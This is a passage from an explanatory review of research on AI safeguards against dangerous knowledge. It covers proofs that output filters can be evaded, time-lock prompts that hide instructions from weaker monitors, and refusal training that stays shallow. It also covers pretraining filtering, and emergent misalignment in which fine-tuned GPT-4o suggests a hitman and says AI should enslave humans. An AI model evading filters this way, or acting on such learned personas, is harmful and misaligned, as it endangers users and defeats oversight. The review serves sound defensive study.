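If *Φ(a)* is 0.99 and *γₛ* is 5, a jailbreak exists with a probability of at least 95 percent. If *γₛ* is 100, the guarantee falls to zero. Safety training is supposed to concentrate models in that region, so the claim that jailbreaks are "unavoidable" holds only if the training does this badly enough. The theorem also assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers available in the model. Su and colleagues cite experiments to support this assumption, but a sceptic would want it proved rather than assumed.

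Their diagnosis led to a change in training. The usual method rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, which preserves some probability of harmful answers. Su and colleagues instead compared the model's answers to harmful prompts with the earlier version's answers to safer rewordings of those prompts. The average success rate of attacks fell modestly, from 42 to 37 percent on one standard set of harmful requests and from 28 to 21 percent on another.

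### Can a filter judge what a text means?

A developer who cannot make a model safe might add a separate system to check its inputs and outputs. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no such system can reliably judge meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which rules out any general procedure that always decides correctly whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs behave maliciously and others don't, so no filter can correctly classify every program that a model might write as malicious or not.

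Rice's theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues admit that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which are finite, or to real answers, which have a maximum length. They argue that checking what programs do is still very hard in practice, as decades of work on virus detection have shown.

They therefore give a second proof for answers of limited length. They assume that a model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user specifies, and that an encoded dangerous text is still dangerous if the user can decode it. For any harmless text and any dangerous one, some reversible code turns the dangerous text into the harmless one, and a filter that sees only the answer cannot detect whether the user has that code. The filter must then treat the harmless text as dangerous too, so by this reasoning it has to block everything or allow everything.

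The proof's standard is so strict that it would count a weather report as dangerous because the report spells out dangerous text in some code that somebody might know. If the user had to build that code around the dangerous text, he already had the text and learned nothing from the model. The threat is real only when the user can choose a code in advance without knowing the answer and the model can encode the answer accurately. The strict result also no longer holds if the filter sees the request as well as the answer.

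Their third argument is that harmless parts can be combined into something dangerous. Malicious software may consist of functions that each appear in ordinary programs. Someone can ask for each function in a separate conversation, get only harmless answers, and put them together himself. A filter that examines one conversation at a time would not detect this.

This requires the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In an extreme case, a model that can type the alphabet has supplied the parts of every dangerous text, but only someone who could already write the text could assemble it from those letters. Novices often don't know how the parts fit together, so the problem is probably worse with trained users, who may need only a few missing pieces.

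A follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), measures how much each answer raises a person's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If each answer can leak at most *ε* units of information, then *k* answers leak at most *kε*, plus a correction when the answers depend on one another. One way to enforce the limit on each answer is to return a real answer with probability *t* and a blank otherwise, where *t* is *ε* divided by the most that any single answer could leak.

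The method can withhold nearly all real answers. Suppose the worst answer could leak 2 units, and a developer wants no more than 0.1 units to leak over 20 independent answers. Each answer may then leak 0.005 units, so *t* = 0.005 / 2 = 0.0025, and the user gets one real answer for every 400 questions. Honest users face the same limit, because the method can't distinguish them from attackers. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that limiting leakage also limits how much an honest user can learn, unless he wants to know something sufficiently different from what an attacker wants to know.

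A developer can avoid some of this loss by looking at everything an account has asked over several months, instead of treating each conversation separately as the calculation does. The 2023 paper recommends measures like this, including monitoring users and controlling access, and argues that developers should treat dangerous answers as a security problem.

### Requests that a weaker filter cannot read

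*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can catch most dangerous requests. The proof depends on a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation.

The sender picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them to get *n*, and picks another number *r*. The key to the message is the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. Cryptographers believe that anyone who does not know the two primes has to square *t* times in a row, starting from *r*, and that computing in parallel does not help. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The sender can therefore choose *t* so that a large model has time to unlock the message but a smaller, faster filter does not.

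Ball and colleagues then hide the locked message in an ordinary-looking prompt. Writing involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and the sender uses the locked message to make them. Because the message looks random, the prompt looks like any other. The model recovers the message, unlocks it and follows its instructions.

No ordinary model does this. Ball and colleagues build theirs specially for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones, as in 2016, when thieves stole more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a fair warning, but it does not make the construction likely in a chatbot. The proof also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. They defend this by arguing that anyone with a trustworthy filter as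 powerful as the model would have no reason to use the untrusted model. Even much more powerful filters fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, but then the model is actively helping the attacker.

Ball and colleagues have a similar theorem for filters that read answers, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. But it requires that the harm be undetectable in the answer itself. They note that filters are trivial to build where people can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. Plain instructions for making a known weapon have to be readable by the person who asked, so a filter should be able to read them too. The theorem is more worrying for a new design whose danger nobody can judge without making it, which is the kind of help that would matter to experts.

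Ball and colleagues conclude that black-box access (using a model without seeing its weights) is not enough to make it safe. This is a serious problem for an outside auditor, but a developer has the weights. Glukhov's 2023 paper also leaves out methods that read a model's internal activity, though Glukhov and colleagues doubt that these could offer guarantees. Neither set of proofs establishes Amodei's third premise, that trying inputs is the *only* way to discover a jailbreak.

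### What developers can guarantee

A developer can make dangerous answers impossible by allowing the model to give only answers approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues described such a system in 2023 and observed that the model would become a large lookup table. Even then, someone would have to check combinations of the approved answers, which could take an unreasonable amount of work.

Less drastic guarantees exist for models with a narrow job. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) considers systems such as customer support bots, which have no reason to discuss anything outside their subject. Its method puts a proven upper limit on the probability of an answer outside the permitted domain, even when the user is trying to get one. In the paper's tests, the limits were tight and the method caused few additional refusals. A shop could use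 it to keep its chatbot away from virology, but it would not prevent dangerous answers from an assistant sold to virologists, because those answers lie inside the permitted domain.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a guarantee for general-purpose models, as long as the developer has several of them. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, then calculates how likely each of the *k* models was to produce it. If the developer believes that at least *s* of the models are safe, the algorithm accepts the answer with this probability:

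*average of the s smallest likelihoods / average of all k likelihoods*

If the algorithm rejects an answer, it tries again, and after *R* rejections it gives no answer. Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three are equally likely to produce an answer, the algorithm always accepts it. If the compromised model has a 0.3 probability of producing an answer and the other two each have a one-in-a-million probability, the algorithm accepts that answer about once in 100,000 times. For any prompt, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. The algorithm doesn't require anyone to know which models are safe, define "unsafe" or look inside a network.

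The algorithm may often decline to answer, since models trained separately rarely word a long answer the same way. Kalai and colleagues also expect it to help less against jailbreaks than against hidden flaws planted in a single model, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once. Dangerous scientific knowledge presents the same difficulty. If all the models learned it from similar text and give it out in response to the same prompt, the algorithm accepts the answer because the models agree.

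### Existence and frequency

Wolf's theorem concerns whether a bad input exists. A company with millions of customers also wants to know how often the model will fail, which is a different quantity:

*frequency = Σ D(x) × p(x)*

Here *D(x)* is the share of requests that are input *x*, *p(x)* is the chance that *x* gets a dangerous answer, and the sum is over all inputs. An existence theorem shows that *p(x)* is high for some *x*, but gives no information about *D(x)*.

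Suppose a model always gives a dangerous answer to certain inputs, and these make up one in 10¹⁵ of the requests people ordinarily send. A service that handles a billion requests a day would receive one about every 2,700 years. For most products, that would count as perfect safety. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that proofs that perfect safety is impossible also apply to systems with a small permitted error rate, but the theorems of Wolf, Su, Glukhov and Ball give no estimate of how often ordinary use would produce a dangerous answer.

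An attacker can try an input, see how the model responds and adjust the next one, so he might find in an afternoon a failure that the public's ordinary requests would not trigger in centuries. The weights are the same, but *D* has changed. A model's failure rate therefore depends on *D*, and how hard it is to find a bad input by searching can matter more than how common such inputs are.

Which rate matters depends on the danger. Wrong advice about cleaning products endangers a model's ordinary users, so the average over ordinary requests is a reasonable measure. With weapons, the requests that matter come from a few people who may keep trying, and they could succeed even if the average over everyone else's requests looks excellent.

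## Experiments on training and on models' inner workings

A jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge that a model never acquired, so researchers have tried to leave hazardous science out of pretraining.

### Leaving the text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter had two stages. A program searched each document for technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on sensitive biology, and about 92 percent of documents passed this check. A small classifier then determined which of the flagged documents to remove. A strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

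To see what the models had failed to learn, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a second version in which the model scores each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options.

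| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, with the classifier in the last stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

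When the models could not compare the answer options, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they still scored about ten points above that level, which could be due to leftover knowledge or just skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering weakened other abilities only slightly, and using the classifier in the last stage removed most of that loss.

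O'Brien and colleagues further trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out, and the models still resisted learning it. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to hazardous text. Circuit breaking did about as well on ordinary tests, but its effect quickly wore off when the team trained the model on general text unrelated to biology. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

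Circuit breaking is an unlearning method, meaning that it tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Its failure here suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights and the method had only blocked the usual route to it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review many other unlearning methods and conclude that current ones fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

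O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that filtering is permanent. Their longest attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two processors, which they call a modest amount of training in absolute terms. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The makers of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, even though these contain only fairly harmless material.

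Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a model it describes only as medium-sized. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that the filtered model scored 30.8 percent on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7 percent for an unfiltered one. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they count only the score above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same measure, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* produced a reduction of about two thirds, averaged over the two versions of the test. The models and filters differed, so this doesn't show that one team's method is better. Anthropic's filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, coding, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

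Anthropic's team also had trouble predicting which filter would work. They tested their classifiers on sample documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, was the most accurate. But when they added it as a second check on the real training text, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of hazardous material than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the samples were too unlike real documents.

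### Does filtering work at scale?

All these models are far smaller than the ones that worry developers, so it matters a lot whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could keep most of an article and hide only its medical passages.

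Filtering worked better in the larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. The models with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers had worried that a model must know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

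Filtering produces a single model with fixed knowledge, which is a problem when a vaccine laboratory needs the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that puts each sensitive subject in a removable part of the network. While the model trains on virology text, the general weights stay frozen and only the virology module learns. The developer can later delete the module for most customers and keep it for approved ones. With four subjects, each of which can be kept or removed, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

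Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The team measured how well the models predicted text but did not test what the models could help a person do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

Anthropic also suggests that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them cleanly. This seems likely for several of the kinds of help that matter most. A filter can remove papers about a particular pathogen, but the ability to work out why an experiment failed comes from ordinary laboratory science, and a model without that ability would be of little use to biologists.

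Outsiders also don't know how much filtering companies do. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, and hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular, from an open-weight model's training data. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Her colleague O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still train an open-weight model on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

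### Facts that nobody wrote down

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of their defences worked when the team combined further training with supplied text. They point out that anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. That is a fair reply when the answer is a single fact in a single paper, but it is weaker for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

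A model might also work out a missing fact during training. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* with a harmless fact, the identity of a city. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far a place with a code name, such as "City 50337", was from known cities. The place was Paris, but no statement said so, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. They repeated this with four other cities. When asked which city the code name stood for, the models named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. They could also pick out a typical food from that city's country.

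No single training example contained the answer. In another task, the models saw individual coin flips and had to learn how biased the coin was. The team calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a 70 percent chance of heads from an 80 percent chance with 90 percent confidence. The fine-tuned models' probabilities showed which of the two coins a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. The models gave these probabilities without writing out any reasoning that a person could have monitored.

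Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of that time were unlikely to do this with anything dangerous. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the more complicated arithmetic functions, and results varied a lot with the wording of the question. The experiment also gave the models thousands of clues on one narrow subject, whereas clues to a hazardous fact would be scattered through ordinary text. And the models had already learned about Paris before the experiment, so they only had to connect it to a code name, which is much easier than reconstructing a laboratory method.

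Treutlein and colleagues found that the larger model, GPT-4, filled gaps better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and today's models are far more capable than either. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. No public experiment has measured which effect is stronger in models as large as those companies now sell. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not recover much of the missing biology on their own, but they had only 6.9 billion weights, so they would be less likely to do so than larger models.

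### Why refusal is uneven

Since companies can't count on removing the knowledge, they also depend on refusal training. Refusals are uneven partly because this training mostly affects how a response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared the open-weight model families Llama 2 and Gemma before and after safety training. The training greatly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens in responses to harmful requests, but changed those of later tokens much less.

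So if a response happens to begin as an answer, the model continues it much as it would have before safety training. This would explain why some requests in Larsen's experiment got a full refusal on one attempt and a full answer on another.

Developers can train models to keep suppressing unsafe text further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses unsafe text at each of the first 128 tokens of a response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as under a standard method. So the shallowness that Qi and colleagues found comes at least partly from how companies train their models.

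A second finding is stranger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at the activations of three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text, and at each token they form a long list, or vector, *h*. The team averaged the vectors for harmful requests that a model refused, then for harmless requests that it accepted, and gave each new request a score:

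*s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)*

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive score means the request resembles the harmful ones. The interesting cases were the mistakes, where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the user's request, most of the harmful requests that the model went on to answer still scored as harmful, so the network had detected the harm in them. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they scored like requests that the model accepts.

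To check that these were two separate signals, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as one about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model answered yes when they strengthened the harmfulness signal inside the network, and no when they strengthened the refusal signal. It answered no because that is how a refusal sounds, even though here the word meant that the request was safe. The two signals therefore have different effects, and a model can have one without the other.

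They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal mostly intact, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes the harmfulness signal. Similarly, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. Some companies now use signals like these in live safeguards.

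This fits a pattern that Uppaal and colleagues saw in models' behavior, where a model had answered a question that it classified as risky. However, Zhao's harmful requests came from public test sets and were openly harmful, so we can't assume that the signal would be as clear for dual-use questions.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, the user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested a hitman to a user who wrote that she was tired of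 her husband, and it answered a question about philosophy with the view that AI should enslave humans.

On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful in this way, compared with none of the original model's. The share rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The team call this emergent misalignment. They did not expect it, and they argue that a mature science of alignment should predict when such things happen. The paper is from 2026, but the team first reported the effect in 2025.

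Training on the same insecure code had no such effect if the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picked up on the bad intent implied by giving insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers mainly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples, so a developer who tested it only with ordinary questions could have missed most of the problem.

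Filtering the training data might not help either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment in which researchers removed every number with a sinister association, such as 666, before training, but misalignment still passed from one model to the other. No one has shown that knowledge about weapons can pass between models this way, but the result shows that people can't always tell from reading the training text what a model will learn.

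Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times. In October, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported that models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport gave harmful answers 27 to 35 percent of the time when tested on other subjects.

The models in Betley's main experiment usually kept refusing openly harmful requests, so the results don't show that training on insecure code makes a model give weapons advice. Models that the team had deliberately fine-tuned to accept such requests did accept them, but showed much less of the broader misbehaviour. The experiment shows how poorly developers can foresee the side effects of ordinary training, which matters because companies fine-tune their models constantly.

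Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found part of the mechanism. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. They broke the activations into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable subject or style. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became much more active after the fine-tuning, and they could increase or reduce the harmful behaviour by strengthening or weakening the feature. A few hundred good examples were enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a second team that found such features, and another study suggesting that a general change of character is easier for a model to learn than a narrow bad habit.

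That explanation came only after the surprising result, but researchers have since made some progress towards prediction. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning. From these activations, they could partly predict how well the model would answer each question afterwards. However, they already knew which questions to ask and which kind of training to worry about.

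### What researchers can read inside a model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, is the most detailed public attempt to follow a large model's computation. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, with a method called circuit tracing. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model using features. Then, for each prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

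In some of the graphs for harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular kinds of harm, which the model had apparently learned in pretraining. These fed into a general feature for harmful requests that seemed to come from fine-tuning. They also traced a jailbreak in which the model started to explain how to make a bomb. According to the graph, the model began its answer before it had combined the parts of the disguised request into a representation of a dangerous subject. Features that favour grammatical text then led it to finish the sentence, and it refused at the start of the next one. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that the first few tokens are important.

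Lindsey and colleagues explain one failure well, but they chose a jailbreak that people already knew about. They write that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only part of the computation, because the readable network is an imperfect copy of the model. The method would also be slow to apply widely, since a person has to study each graph.

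A better test of Amodei's argument would be to find something nobody had thought to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, come closest. They compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and the difference revealed the subject even when the models were processing random, unrelated text. The researchers therefore did not need to guess what to ask the models about.

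However, the method needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and it detects a recent, concentrated change. A model learns virology in pretraining along with everything else, so there is no earlier copy that has all the rest but lacks the virology. Minder and colleagues also argue that narrow fine-tuning is an unrealistic substitute for how companies train models, and that mixing in ordinary text would make experiments more realistic. If they are right, researchers who practise on narrowly fine-tuned models may overestimate how much their tools can find in companies' models.

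### Can anyone list what a model knows?

No published method can produce a list of a model's dangerous knowledge from its weights. Zhao's harmfulness signal shows how a network responds to a request, but a network could register a request as harmful without containing the answer. Circuit tracing explains how a model reached a particular answer, so someone has to ask the question first. Features are somewhat like an index, since each one tends to correspond to a subject. But a feature for viruses might support anything from a school textbook's account to expert troubleshooting, and it would look much the same in either case.

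Controlling how a model learns from its training data has worked better than examining the trained model's internals to find out what it knows. A developer who filters the training text or confines it to a module has at least a rough record of what the model should not know. Interpretability can help with filtering. Rathi and Radford, for example, used features from another model to label the medical tokens they wanted to remove. But the record covers only the subjects the developer thought of, and it can't include facts the model inferred for itself, so the developer still has to test the finished model with questions.

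These results partly support the second premise of Amodei's argument, that developers cannot reliably remove dangerous knowledge or withhold it. Removing knowledge after pretraining looks about as hard as he suggested, but leaving it out beforehand looks more promising than he allowed, at least for specialised facts in small models. The results are more consistent with the third premise, that trying inputs is the only way to find a jailbreak. Zhao's and Lindsey's teams could explain why jailbreaks worked, but they started from jailbreaks that people had already found by trying inputs.

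In the same essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Published work is still well short of that. Researchers can detect certain problems when they know what to look for, such as a harmful request that a model is about to answer or a persona that bad training data has strengthened. They have not shown that they can find most problems in a leading commercial model, or estimated what share they miss. Anthropic may have better unpublished tools, and the field has moved quickly since 2024, so it could still meet the goal. Even then, detecting most problems is a low standard for weapons, because a single undetected failure could matter more than all the ones the tools caught.

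## Tests before release: what a clean result proves

Developers question a finished model before releasing it because nobody can list its knowledge from its weights. They mostly rely on three kinds of test. A knowledge benchmark measures what information the model can provide, using a fixed set of questions with known answers. A refusal test consists of requests the model should decline, usually mixed with harmless ones it should answer. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely to see how much it knows and how much help it will give.

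SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, ran all three on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI gave SecureBio a week with two unreleased versions and switched off the filters for biological content. On the knowledge benchmarks, the newer version scored above the human experts. The refusal test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts that experts sorted into ones a model should refuse and ones it should answer. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but SecureBio drew no firm conclusion from this, because GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on.

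For the red-teaming, three biologists with PhDs spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. The models usually kept to concepts and withheld practical detail, though some refusals weakened when the experts reworded a request. In one response, the newer version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real but still unpublished study. SecureBio did not systematically try jailbreaks, so it could not say whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

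### The Virology Capabilities Test

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) among the three most common public biorisk benchmarks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test's developers recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, many of them at a conference, and asked them for problems from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

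The 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each one in a double-blind process, and SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The team also excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities, even though, according to Epoch AI, they could use the internet. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts on the questions they had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, had already passed the median expert. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and found that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between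 November 2022 and April 2025.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio has since revised the benchmark, which now has 279 questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no image. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, and Beam scored 52 percent. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the same questions. These scores can't be compared with GPT-5.5's, which came from a different set of questions, but anyone can now download a model that scores far above the expert average on these 107.

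The experts scored low partly because the marking is strict. Each question in the revised test lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would have a 1 in 16 chance of answering correctly with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

SecureBio suggests another reason. The official answer to each question is what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying it. Models learn from the writings of the whole field, so they may reproduce its consensus better than most of its members can. In that case, a model with a high score gives the advice a good colleague would give, which is valuable to someone whose experiment has failed. SecureBio also found a few questions on which the models consistently gave a different answer from the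 official one. As scores rise, it becomes harder to tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong.

A high score on the VCT does not show how hazardous a model's help would be, because the test covers standard methods that researchers use every day for good purposes. Its questions also start with a well-described problem, and a beginner may not know enough to describe one. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get beginners to the point where they need expert advice. That is plausible, but only trials with people can show whether a beginner would then succeed in a laboratory.

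### What 10,000 clean answers prove

Refusal tests raise a statistical problem. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests and gets 10,000 refusals. If each request had the same probability *p* of drawing a dangerous answer, the chance of *n* refusals in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent standard excludes any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that remains is the solution of

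*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

which is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate the tests allow | Failures at that rate in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we still can't tell whether it would never fail or would fail 300 times in a million requests.

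Even this assumes that the tests are independent. A developer could get 10,000 clean answers by sending 100 prompts 100 times each. That would be good evidence that the model reliably refuses those 100 prompts, but much weaker evidence about any others. If failures depend mainly on the wording, *n* is closer to 100 and the ceiling is about 3 percent. Graders also make mistakes, and if the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the ceiling doubles to 6/*n*.

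The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble the requests the model will get after release. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model gives a dangerous answer to a tenth of these. That alone produces 100 failures per million requests. Ten million clean tests of the familiar kinds would set a ceiling of 0.3 failures per million, but the actual rate would be more than 300 times higher. Attackers make this worse because they look for requests the testers missed.

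### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would have to wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

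Engineers could also try to show that a program is reliable by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims of reliability.

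Chatbots are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once and count individual requests. Flight software may take ten inputs every second, so a single mission involves hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. For a chatbot, three billion tests without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one per billion requests. A service that handles a billion requests a day answers that many in three days, so the testing would be expensive but would not take a million years. It would be harder to judge three billion answers correctly and to make the requests realistic. A failure rate at the upper limit could still mean one dangerous answer a day from such a service.

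Butler and Finelli also reject estimating a combined failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions of a program. The calculation works only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can demonstrate at such low rates. The same caution applies to a model with a filter. If the model answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and the filter misses one in 1,000, together they let through one in a million when their failures are unrelated, but one in 1,000 when the same requests defeat both.

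### Forecasting a failure that nobody has seen

Counting refusals throws away information. A model may refuse two requests when one had a one-in-ten chance of getting a dangerous answer and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability of a request, and use it to predict failures that have not yet happened. The method has four steps:

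1. Take a sample of a few hundred or a thousand requests and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each, either from the model's own token probabilities or by generating many answers.
2. Keep the ten highest values and convert each into a score, *ψ = −log(−log p)*.
3. Fit a straight line, *log(1/n) = aψ + b*, where 1/*n* is the share of requests that score at least *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability.

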